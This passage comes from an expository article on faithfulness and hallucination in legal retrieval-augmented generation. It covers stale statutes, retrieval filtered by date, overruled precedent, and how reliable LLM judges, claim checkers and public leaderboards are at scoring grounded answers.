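Some evaluations score completeness separately. In Das and colleagues' study, GPT-5's answers to the GDPR questions left out about a fifth of the reference claims that were in the retrieved passages. In Cheng and colleagues' test of questions about images, a response must both cover the essential facts and avoid contradictions. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 60%, but did both in only 44%.

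The Ragas software separately scores whether an answer addresses the question, which Es and colleagues intended to penalize incomplete answers. It has a model write questions that the answer would fit, then measures how similar they are to the original question. The tenant's answer would probably score well even without the sentence about the list, because it would still be recognizable as an answer to a question about deductions.

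### Two meanings of "grounded"

Magesh and colleagues needed labels that lawyers could apply to whole responses. They labeled each response for correctness and, if it was correct, for groundedness. Their examples are responses to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate and relevant | It does. |
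| Incorrect | Contains inaccurate information | It does not. |
| Refusal | Gives no answer or an irrelevant one | The tool asks for a different question. |
| Grounded | Cites valid and relevant authority for its key propositions | It does, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognized the right. |
| Misgrounded | Cites a source that does not support the claim or does not apply | It does, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. |
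| Ungrounded | Cites nothing for its key propositions | It does, with no citation. |

A response is a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and accurate if it is correct and grounded. Refusals and ungrounded responses count as incomplete, because a response with no citation doesn't make a false statement about any source. By these definitions, the commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

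Magesh and colleagues warn that they don't use "grounded" in the usual computer science sense, in which a response is grounded if it adheres to the documents supplied, whether or not they are relevant or accurate. They require support from the legal authority that governs the question. If the retriever supplies a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it accurately, a computer scientist would call the response grounded, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded.

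The labels therefore depend on whose definition one uses. If the tenant's answer contained only the 30-day claim, with a citation to the old statute, Butler and Butler would call it grounded but incorrect, while Magesh and colleagues would call it a hallucination. If it contained only the claim about owing double, with no citation, Butler and Butler would call it a hallucination because the retrieved passage doesn't support it, while Magesh and colleagues would call it correct but ungrounded, and so incomplete.

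Magesh and colleagues chose the legal sense because they wanted to evaluate the retriever and the model together. That sense suits a lawyer deciding whether to rely on a tool, but an engineer repairing the tool needs the narrower one, because "misgrounded" can mean either that the retriever found the wrong case or that the model misread the right one. Their scheme also can't show how often a false answer was faithful to its documents, because it applies the groundedness labels only to correct responses. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) can't show this either, because it checks the truth of a name or other detail in a summary only when the document doesn't support it. Neither scheme would have a separate category for the 30-day claim.

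Companies have used "hallucination" loosely too. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, but Magesh and colleagues found that this could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. By that standard, they argue, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, would also be hallucination-free. Executives at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, used the word inconsistently. One appeared to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response.

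A real citation that does not support its claim may be more dangerous than an invented one because it is harder to detect. A lawyer who looks up an invented case finds that it does not exist, but a lawyer checking a real case has to read it, work out what authority it has and compare it with the claim.

### True claims from memory

Researchers still disagree about whether a system should add true claims that its documents do not support. For the tenant, the claim about owing double may be the most useful sentence in the answer, because it gives the landlord a reason to pay on time. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions in summaries and compare them to a sports writer's knowledge of the game, which makes the report better. A good lawyer also tells clients about rules they did not think to ask about.

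The opposing argument is that a reader can't check such a claim against the answer's sources. Butler and Butler argue that a false but verifiable conclusion can always be proved false, while a true but unverifiable one can never be proved true. That overstates the tenant's problem, since the tenant could prove the claim by finding the penalty section. But the tenant would have to do the research that the tool was supposed to save, with no hint from the answer about where to look.

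A missing citation can also hide an unreliable source. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated propositions from overruled or reversed cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the tool writes the statement first, adds citations afterwards and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as no longer good law. If so, the claims that most need checking would be the ones without a citation.

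The case for additions also depends on how often they are true. Few were true in the old systems that Maynez and colleagues tested. In the study by Das and colleagues, 8.6% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were unsupported but matched the reference answer, while 5.6% were unsupported and didn't match. With the same retriever on Luxembourg's civil code, the figures were 3.7% and 4.9%. For the much smaller Llama 3 8B, with a retriever that matches words, they were 5.9% and 17.9% on the civil code. Some of the claims that didn't match may have been true, so these figures probably understate accuracy. Newer models may also do better. Even so, a reader who accepted GPT-5's additions on trust would have been taking a considerable risk.

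Jin and colleagues argue that the right policy depends on what the user wants. A tenant who asks what the lease says about deposits wants its contents, even if a clause is unlawful. But if the tenant asks what the landlord owes, they want the law, and would want to be told if the retrieved document were wrong. This seems right about what an answer should contain, but it doesn't settle how to present claims from the model's memory. A tenant asking about the law still needs to know which claims have a source.

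A system could also add nothing and reply that the passage does not mention a penalty. That reply would be faithful, but a test whose reference answer included the penalty would mark it wrong. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer questions from company documents, gives this as one way a response can be faithful but incorrect, because it rightly acknowledges that evidence is missing but leaves an answerable question unanswered.

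It is better for the tenant if the model searches again for a source for the remembered penalty. If the second search finds the penalty section, the model can cite it, and the claim is both supported and true. If the search finds nothing, the model can mention the possible penalty in a separate sentence, marked as having no source, so the tenant knows to look it up before demanding double from the landlord.

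## Why does faithfulness matter more where information changes quickly?

Es and colleagues singled out law because its information is "constantly evolving", but they didn't explain why that makes faithfulness matter more. Retrieval can supply text written after the model was trained, but that text improves the answer only if the model follows it instead of what it learned in training.

Suppose the model learned in training that a landlord has 30 days to return a deposit, and the retriever finds the amended section, which gives 21. A faithful system answers 21 days, while an unfaithful one may still answer 30. If the legislature had not changed the deadline, both systems would have correctly answered 30 days.

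To test their software, Es and colleagues wrote questions from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. These events came after the model's reported training date, so the model was very unlikely to know the answers already.

### A simple calculation

A simplified calculation shows how much faithfulness is worth. Suppose the model follows the retrieved context with probability *f* and otherwise answers from memory. The context is current with probability *k* and memory with probability *m*, and an answer is correct whenever the one it rests on is current. Then

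P(correct) = *fk* + (1 − *f*)*m* = *m* + *f*(*k* − *m*)

Raising *f* therefore improves accuracy in proportion to *k* − *m*, which is how much more reliable the context is than memory. The numbers below are invented.

| | *k* | *m* | Accuracy at *f* = 0.7 | Accuracy at *f* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing law, fresh index | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.845 | 0.915 |
| Settled law, fresh index | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
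| Changing law, stale index | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.530 | 0.510 |

In a settled field, the model's memory of the law is almost as accurate as the index, so extra faithfulness improves accuracy very little. When the law changes quickly, the accuracy of the model's memory (*m*) falls, and the gap between it and the accuracy of the index (*k*) widens, provided that someone keeps the index up to date. If nobody does, *k* falls as well, and a more faithful system can be less accurate than a less faithful one.

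The formula ignores refusals and misreadings, and it treats *f* as the same for every question, which it probably isn't. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, describes experiments from 2024 in which altered passages influenced models less on facts that change regularly than on facts that never change. If this holds for current models, they are less likely to follow the context on facts that change regularly, where following it would help most.

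*k* − *m* is not always large in law, either. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports a test in which a model wrote small programs to apply German legal thresholds to past cases. The median program scored 0.843 when the model was given no statute and 0.859 when it was given the version in force at the time, and leaving out a single program could change the ranking. The model had apparently already learned the thresholds, so retrieval added little.

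### Stale memory

In a RAG system, the model's memory can be out of date, the index may not have been refreshed, and old text may have been kept in the database on purpose. Each needs a different remedy.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, measured the effect of stale memory by asking two models 115 questions about German statutes amended after November 1, 2024. The amendments came after the models' training data ended. In one question, a tenant objects by email to a landlord's notice in February 2025. The objection is valid because the civil code has allowed tenants to object in any legible text since January 1, 2025. Before that, the tenant had to sign a letter by hand.

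Without retrieved sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. These scores overstate the models' ability, since many of the questions have yes-or-no answers that a model can guess, and neither model earned full marks for its reasoning on any question. When the researchers supplied provisions in force on the relevant date, the models reached the right outcome on 83% and 87%. One other model drafted the questions and another graded the answers, but legal experts rejected more than half of the drafts, and an expert's grades on a sample of answers were close to the grading model's.

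Newer models will have learned these amendments, but legislatures will have passed others since. Models' memory of law from before their training date is also unreliable. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite articles of Chinese statutes as they stood at different times between 2000 and 2025. All the models did better on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, than on earlier or later ones.

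### A stale index

An operator can fix a stale index by refreshing it. Until then, retrieval can lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would have been right without it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official rules or advice, 100 of them in law. They had in mind changes like the US Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies under *Chevron*.

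In one experiment, models were asked questions they had already answered correctly from memory, this time with one outdated document in the prompt and an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. On the legal questions, Qwen2.5-72B then got 33 of 54 wrong and Llama 3.1 70B got 26 of 75 wrong. GPT-5.5, a stronger model with more knowledge, still gave up 74 of its 83 correct answers on the medical questions.

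In the calculation, *m* is 1 here and *k* is 0, so accuracy is 1 − *f*, and anything that makes the model follow its context more closely makes it less accurate. On medical questions, with a neutrally worded document and no instruction, the smaller Qwen model answered incorrectly 37% of the time and the smaller Llama 30%. Adding an instruction to follow the document, much like the one operators use to keep a RAG system faithful, raised these rates to 75% and 66%.

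The same tendency to follow the document is useful when the document is current. Given up-to-date documents and the same instruction, six open models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. But each document was a single sentence stating the recommended approach. Models have to interpret a real statute, and may not follow it as readily.

A model may rely on an outdated document even when the document is dated. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals by keeping the old text the same and changing only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The right answer changed each time, but Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer in only 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the prompt also included a sentence stating when the old rule had stopped applying, they changed their answers in 50 and 47 cases, respectively. An index of laws should therefore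 record the period in which each text applied, not just its publication date.

### Superseded text that belongs in the database

An up-to-date legal database can contain a lot of law that is no longer in force, because it has to keep old statutes that still govern past events. In another of Prior and colleagues' questions, a German police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the exception for traffic offenses did not take effect until that August, so an answer based on the current code would be wrong.

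Overruled judgments stay for similar reasons. A decision may be bad law on one point but still good law on another, and later judgments often make little sense without the earlier ones. Magesh and colleagues found that a commercial tool presented superseded law as current in several answers.

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the US Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and its "undue burden" standard for judging abortion restrictions. Lexis+ AI still gave that standard as the law. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a decision that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned. LexisNexis's citation checker marked *Reynolds* with a positive symbol. If the model took the standard from that description, its answer was faithful to the source but wrong about current law.

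Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake, but all three articles it cited discuss the reversal, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. A more faithful model would probably have answered correctly here, unless the tool had given it only excerpts that omitted the reversal.

Lexis+ AI stated that the police may make a limited search of a car without a warrant if the driver fails to produce identification. This rule comes from *Arturo D.*, a California case, but Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.* A court usually has to describe a rule before rejecting it, so a search for the rule may well return the judgment that ended it. The model then has to process enough of the judgment to detect that the court rejected the rule.

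Westlaw's tool presented an overruled decision as the Ninth Circuit's view. A panel of three judges usually decides a federal appeal, but a larger group of the court's judges, sitting "en banc", can replace the panel's decision. In this case, the panel held that using the interest on clients' pooled trust accounts for a charitable program automatically counted as a taking of property under the Fifth Amendment. The en banc court overruled the panel and looked at the circumstances instead.

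Westlaw's tool was asked about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court of equity also decide the legal issues in a case. It stated the rule correctly with a citation, then added an exception without one. The wording of the exception appeared only in a search result below the answer, a Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The exception might therefore pass a check against the retrieved text.

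Authority that did not apply to the question contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% of those from Westlaw's tool. These figures include cases from the wrong jurisdiction or court as well as overruled ones, so they are an upper limit on the share due to superseded law.

### When old and new text arrive together

A database that keeps old versions often returns them alongside the new ones, and the model must choose between them. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this outside law with 10,000 questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prefer the most recent information.

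With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, the model answered 81% correctly and 14% wrongly. The same change reduced the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers from 77% to 54%. Putting the newest passage first helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one, so reordering the passages is not a reliable fix.

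A faithfulness check that stops at the first supporting passage will miss these errors. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) found that models, especially larger ones, tend to rely on what they learned in training when passages in the prompt contradict each other. Retrieving everything can therefore lead the model to answer from the knowledge that retrieval was supposed to update.

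Favoring recent documents in the search helps only partly. When Ouyang and colleagues weighted their search engine by date, the share of questions with an outdated document among the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with the needed document also fell, from 87% to 70%. Ahmed and colleagues reordered search results partly by date, which reduced the errors from outdated text by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the benefit depended on having correct dates.

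Preferring recent text is also the wrong rule for law. The German driver's case depends on the law of March 2017, even if the database contains newer versions.

### Retrieving the version in force

Several research teams have instead built systems that store every version of a statute with the dates it took effect and ended. These systems find the relevant date in the question and search only the versions in force on that date, which raises *k* directly.

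Prior and colleagues tested this on 113 questions whose answers depended on an older version of a single provision. The table shows the share of questions on which each model reached the right outcome.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Web search did much worse on questions set before late October 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favor current text. The systems that filtered by date showed no significant difference between the two periods. In a smaller test, the researchers removed the date filter and accuracy dropped substantially, so the filter itself accounted for much of the systems' performance.

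A model given the right version may still use it poorly. Even with the filter, Claude Opus 4.5 earned full marks for its reasoning on only 53% of these questions.

The largest effect comes from French tax law. Article 219 of the tax code set the standard rate of corporate tax at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019 and 25% from 2022, under the same article number and in nearly the same words. A retriever that compares meanings can hardly tell such versions apart. In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected 32,436 versions of articles from French tax legislation and wrote questions about which figure applied on a given date. They scored the answers by matching article numbers and figures, because a model used as a judge might share the tested models' bias toward current law.

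Eleven models averaged 3.0% on 209 questions when answering from memory and 2.7% when using an index of current law only. They averaged 98.3% when using a system that first found the relevant article and then picked the version in force on the date in the question.

The low scores largely reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question that one of the models could answer from memory in four attempts, and nearly all the questions they kept had answers that no longer appear in the current text. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often an index containing only current text fails in practice. In the German threshold test, the current text still contained the older figures, and for years when a threshold had changed, a model reading it did as well as one reading the historical version.

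The 98.3% is more informative because the same models could answer almost every question once they had the right version. But the task was easier than much legal research, since most questions gave the article number and all asked for a single figure.

Systems that let the model run its own searches also need to account for dates, but Fan and colleagues found that they seldom include a date in their queries. They trained a small model to include one and gave it a database of 16 Chinese statutes that listed when each article was in force. For an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the model retrieved the old inheritance law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarized one. The systems without the date filter applied the 2021 civil code and reached the opposite conclusion.

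On a test of finding and copying, which asked for articles as they stood in a given year, the trained system scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the true text, compared with 63.3 for DeepSeek V3.2 answering from memory. Both systems were right only 13% of the time when asked to predict prison sentences.

A date filter also has to use the right date. If the legislature shortens the deadline for returning deposits while a tenant is moving out, the relevant date might be when the lease began, when the tenancy ended or when the tenant asked for the money. The amending law may include a provision that settles this, which the retriever must also find.

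### Changes made by courts

Filtering by date works for statutes because the legislature sets when each version begins and ends. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that retrieval systems have no equivalent yet for changes made by courts. A judgment can change what a statute means without changing its text, and the new meaning may apply only in some courts or only from a certain date.

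Leaving the model to work out which cases are still good law is risky. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested leading models of the time on identifying which US decisions overruled which. The models did worse on older cases, relied on superficial cues, and in open-ended tasks sometimes reported overrulings that were impossible given the dates.

Flags on whole cases are not enough either, as the positive symbol beside *Reynolds* shows. To catch that error, a system would have to record that *Dobbs* ended the undue burden standard in 2022 and apply that change to every passage that describes the standard, even in decisions that remain good law. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends that a system never infer such a change silently. If no authoritative source records the change, the system should tell the user that the question needs a lawyer's interpretation.

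## How is faithfulness measured, and how far can the score be trusted?

The usual score is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved context supports. Es and colleagues designed Ragas to compute it with two requests to a language model. The first request contains the question and the answer, and asks for one or more short statements from each sentence of the answer. The second contains the context and the list of statements. For each statement, the model briefly explains whether the context supports it, then answers yes or no. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. The score is

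F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge accepts.

The tenant's answer has four statements. A judge that allows loose inferences rejects only the one about owing double, so F is 3/4. A strict judge also rejects the one about repainting, so F is 2/4. The instruction to the judge doesn't define "supported", so the same answer can score 0.75 or 0.5 depending on how the judge interprets the word.

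The first request can also distort the score. Suppose the answer had told the tenant that the landlord may deduct the cost of damage only with receipts, which the passage does not mention. If the model shortens this to "the landlord may deduct the cost of damage", the judge accepts a statement the tenant never read, and the error doesn't lower the score.

### The original validation

Es and colleagues tested the score on their 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events. For each page, ChatGPT wrote one question based on the introduction and answered it twice, once with the introduction in the prompt and once without. Two annotators chose the more faithful answer in each pair and agreed in about 95% of cases.

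In 95% of the pairs, Ragas gave the higher score to the answer that the annotators preferred. A simpler method, prompting the model to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, matched the annotators in 72% of the pairs, with ties broken at random. Prompting the model to pick the better answer matched them in 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. These results suggest that splitting an answer into statements helps.

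This test result is weak evidence that the score itself is accurate. The pairs were easy to judge because one answer in each came from a model that had not seen the page and probably knew nothing about the event. The test also checked only which answer scored higher. A judge that gave 0.9 to an answer that deserved 0.5, and 0.6 to one that deserved 0.1, would have passed. Such a test can't tell an operator whether a score of 0.9 means that one claim in ten lacks support.

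*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* later tested the absolute score, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Two experts scored 50 answers to general questions, and their scores differed by at most 0.2 on 96% of the answers. The judge's scores averaged 0.02 higher than one expert's and 0.06 higher than the other's, which is a small bias when averaging over many answers.

A model's average rating can be close to people's even when they disagree about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about policies, people and GPT-5.4 rated how well grounded its answers were on a scale from 0 to 2. The people's ratings averaged 1.63 and the model's 1.67, but Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.40. Kappa tends to be low when most answers get the same rating, which may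 partly explain this result. Even so, someone using GPT-5.4 to find the badly grounded answers would often have picked different ones from the human raters.

### Other kinds of checker

Before LLM judges, researchers mostly used entailment classifiers, which are smaller models trained to estimate how likely a text is to entail a sentence. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) traces this work from FactCC in 2020 to AlignScore in 2023. Some checkers of the period instead answered the same question from the document and from its summary. If the answers differed, the summary was probably wrong. An entailment classifier takes little compute to run, but its user can't tell it how strict to be. Its strictness comes from the labels in its training data, which often follow the looser standard of textual entailment.

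RefChecker, a tool from Amazon researchers, breaks the answer into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (landlord, must return deposit within, 30 days). It then labels each triple as entailed, contradicted or neither. Triples are more uniform than statements, which makes errors easier to locate. They suit biographical facts better than rules, because a triple has no obvious place for a condition such as "after the tenancy ends" or an exception for holiday lets.

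RAGChecker, also from Amazon researchers, compares each claim with both the retrieved passages and a reference answer. If the reference states the law in force, RAGChecker classifies the claim about owing double as correct knowledge from the model's memory, the invented claim about interest as a hallucination, and the outdated 30-day deadline as an error taken from the retrieved text. An engineer can then tell whether to repair the retriever or the model. But someone has to write a reference answer to every question, which Es and colleagues designed Ragas to avoid.

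Other developers train small models specifically to check claims. According to Hobbs and Hinson, MiniCheck showed in 2024 that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at this task. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes two later variations in training: FactCG, which uses networks of linked facts to improve the training examples, and ClearCheck, which trains on several tasks at once.

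Small checkers can do badly on unfamiliar material. *FISCAL* (2025) found that a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck judged only 71.7% of a set of financial claims correctly. Further training on such claims raised its accuracy to 86.7%. The gains were smaller on two financial test sets from other sources, from 69.2% to 75.6% on one and from 58.6% to 62.6% on the other. A checker trained on general text might have similar trouble with statutes.

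In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a question such as "Does this document support this claim?" with a probability instead of text. Hobbs and Hinson's own checker asks two of these models about each part of a claim. It also asks a general-purpose model unless both find the claim supported with high confidence, and it counts a contradiction only if two models report it.

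### One passage at a time or all together

A retriever usually returns several passages, and a checker can use them in two ways. It can compare a claim with all of them together, or with each one separately and keep the best result. If the passages are *p*₁ to *p*ₖ and *v* is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, the two methods compute

joint: *v*(claim, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ)

single: max of *v*(claim, *p*₁), …, *v*(claim, *p*ₖ)

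In the earlier example of the tenant who sublets, the duty to return a deposit follows from a definition in one section and a rule in another. Neither section alone supports the conclusion, so the single method gives 0, but the joint method can give 1.

In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) used the single method to score answers to questions about Canadian case law. They then checked 25 claims from one system that their judge had marked as unsupported. About 40% were hallucinations. The other 60% or so were legitimate syntheses of the retrieved texts, marked as unsupported because their wording differed too much from the originals. Zhao and colleagues did not blame the single method for these errors, but it would produce errors of this kind. In another 25 claims, from a different model, 58% were hallucinations, including confusion between "shall not" and "may not".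 They concluded that the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from 8% to 29%, a range that samples of 25 are too small to narrow much.

The single method can also be too lenient. If one passage gives the old 30-day deadline and another gives the new 21-day one, a claim of 30 days passes because the best passage supports it. A judge that reads both passages together could detect the conflict.

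*Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluation methods that differ in whether they judge a sentence's cited sources together or separately. ALCE joins all the cited sources and checks whether together they support the sentence, then removes one source at a time to find citations that add nothing. ARGUE checks the sentence against each cited source individually. In their own experiments, which included long videos, Martin and colleagues judged sources one at a time because several videos would not fit into the model's input. They acknowledge that this misses inferences that draw on more than one source.

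Text passages usually fit in a judge's input, but the judge can miss details when the input is long. On one set of full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, the six single models with the highest overall averages scored between 63.9% and 67.8%, where guessing gets 50%. Hobbs and Hinson's checker, which divides the summary into parts, scored 76.5%. It also uses more than one model, so dividing the summary may not account for the whole gain. An economical compromise is to check each claim against each passage separately, then check only the claims that fail against all the passages together. This would correctly accept the claim in the subletting case, but it would still wrongly accept the old deadline.

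### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A claim-level rate is the share of claims that lack support, while an answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim. They can differ greatly for the same system. If each of an answer's *n* claims has a probability *p* of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each claim has a 1% chance of error and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). With a 5% error rate, the chance is 64%. For 95% of 20-claim answers to be free of errors, the claim-level rate would have to be about 0.26%.

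Errors in real answers are probably not independent, because a model that misreads a passage may make several mistakes about it. Clustering lowers the share of answers that contain an error. If 1% of claims are bad, that share would be 20% if no answer had more than one bad claim, but only 1% if every claim in the affected answers was bad. Assuming independence therefore gives a share close to the highest possible.

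The claim-level rate is more useful to an engineer comparing two versions of a system, because it shows small improvements. A lawyer who intends to file the whole answer needs to know how often answers contain any error. Neither rate measures how serious an error is, so a wrong deadline counts the same as a wrong middle initial.

Some methods score whole sentences instead, so a sentence with three supported claims and one unsupported one fails completely. A system can therefore improve its score by writing short sentences with one claim each. Martin and colleagues compared both approaches by ranking report-writing systems on how well their citations supported their claims, then comparing each ranking with one based on human judgments. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Scoring by claim gave 0.79 and scoring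 by sentence gave 0.66.

### How often checkers are wrong

The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* tested seven prompts with each of three models, using about 400 answers that people had labeled. GPT-4o accepted 98% of the ungrounded answers with one prompt and only 18% with another, but with the second prompt it rejected 39% of the grounded answers. Even with the prompts the designers selected, one for each model, the models accepted between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded answers.

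Plain accuracy hid this. With its most lenient prompt, GPT-4o accepted nearly every answer and still agreed with the human labels on 84% of them, because most of the answers were grounded. Researchers therefore often use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%.

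Those three models are now old, but newer judges still make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested judges for the second version of the leaderboard on 320 labeled answers. Their published figures imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers and wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 grounded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly rejected 42. The team chose these two models as the leaderboard's judges because they had the best balance of errors among those tested.

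Judging a single claim is easier than judging a whole answer. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90% of about 100 claims and with a second annotator on 95% of another 100 or so. GPT-5.2 agreed on 82% and 94%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both labeled, so the judges did about as well as a second person. Most of GPT-5.2's disagreements with the first annotator were over 12 claims that it labeled overstated and the annotator accepted, which may be differences in strictness more than mistakes.

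LLM-AggreFact, the largest public comparison of checkers, has 29,320 human-labeled test claims from eleven collections. In October 2025, *HalluGuard* (2025) listed the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck at an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%. By November 2026, the best published average was 79.45%, from a decision model called nimble-v4-max. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company makes GauntletScore, measured 79.51% for their own checker, which is statistically tied with nimble-v4-max.

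Average scores hide large differences between test collections. The leading checkers score between 87% and 91% on RAGTruth, which consists of output from RAG systems. On ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists in many fields, they all score about 60%, little better than guessing, although errors in some of the human labels may contribute to the low scores.

Hobbs and Hinson also report the two kinds of error separately. The two decision models in their checker each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If the true share of unsupported claims is *u*, such a checker will report

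0.67*u* + 0.11(1 − *u*) = 0.11 + 0.56*u*

The table applies this formula to four values of *u*.

| True share unsupported | Share the checker reports | Share of its flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 6% |
| 5% | 14% | 24% |
| 25% | 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 33% | 80% |

The checker therefore overstates the error rate of a good system and understates that of a bad one. It can still show which of two systems is better if it makes the same kinds of mistake on both, but it shrinks the difference between them by almost half. The effect is worse for whole answers. If its mistakes were independent, the checker would wrongly flag at least one claim in 90% of perfectly faithful answers with 20 claims. Its error rates on an operator's own documents may differ from those on the benchmark, so the operator needs people to label a sample of claims before using this formula to correct the score.

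Agreement between checkers is more informative than a single verdict. When both decision models were highly confident that a claim had support, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this settled only 20% of the claims. Changing the judge can also change many verdicts. Zhao and colleagues repeated their evaluation with two other judges, whose verdicts on individual claims correlated with the original judge's at 0.68 and 0.73.

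### Errors in the human labels

All these tests treat human labels as correct. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four widely used benchmarks in which people had given each summary a single label. In principle, one unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful. The study had five models judge each sentence separately, then compared the human label with the average and the lowest of the sentence verdicts. On two of the benchmarks, the human labels followed the average more closely for all five models. On the other two, they did so for three of the five. Annotators apparently often passed summaries that were mostly right.

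The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labeled faithful although all five models had rejected at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the benchmark. An annotator reviewed 78 of the rejected sentences from all four benchmarks and found 61 of them unfaithful. The sample is small, but it shows that a strict checker can lose points for correctly rejecting a sentence, and a checker that misses some unfaithful sentences may agree better with the labels.

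Labels for overall quality are even less useful. In Martin and colleagues' test with videos, people's ratings of whole articles barely correlated with other people's judgments of whether the videos supported the claims (average tau of 0.12). A reader's general impression of an answer therefore can't replace checking its claims.

### Public leaderboards

The grounding test on Google's FACTS leaderboard fails an answer if it contains even one ungrounded claim, and averages each model's score over the two judges. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Newer models did not always do better than the ones they replaced. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, nearly 20 points below GPT-5.

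The judges' mistakes make these scores hard to interpret. If the error rates from the 320 labeled answers applied to every model, a perfectly faithful model would score about 78%, and a model with an ungrounded claim in every answer would score about 42%. The top model would then already be near the maximum. But o3 scored 36.2%, below that minimum, so the error rates must differ between models, or the deduction for evasive answers must have lowered its score. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the full set of tests that models have considerable room to improve. For grounding, part of the gap may come from judges rejecting faithful answers.

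Judge models may also favor models from their own family. In the first version of the leaderboard, models rated their own outputs about 3% higher on average than those of other models. The designers use several judges to reduce this effect, but both current judges come from companies whose models are in the ranking.

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs another leaderboard. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A detector that Vectara also sells gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The resulting rate is answer-level because the detector scores each summary as a whole. When Vectara introduced the current set of articles in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%.

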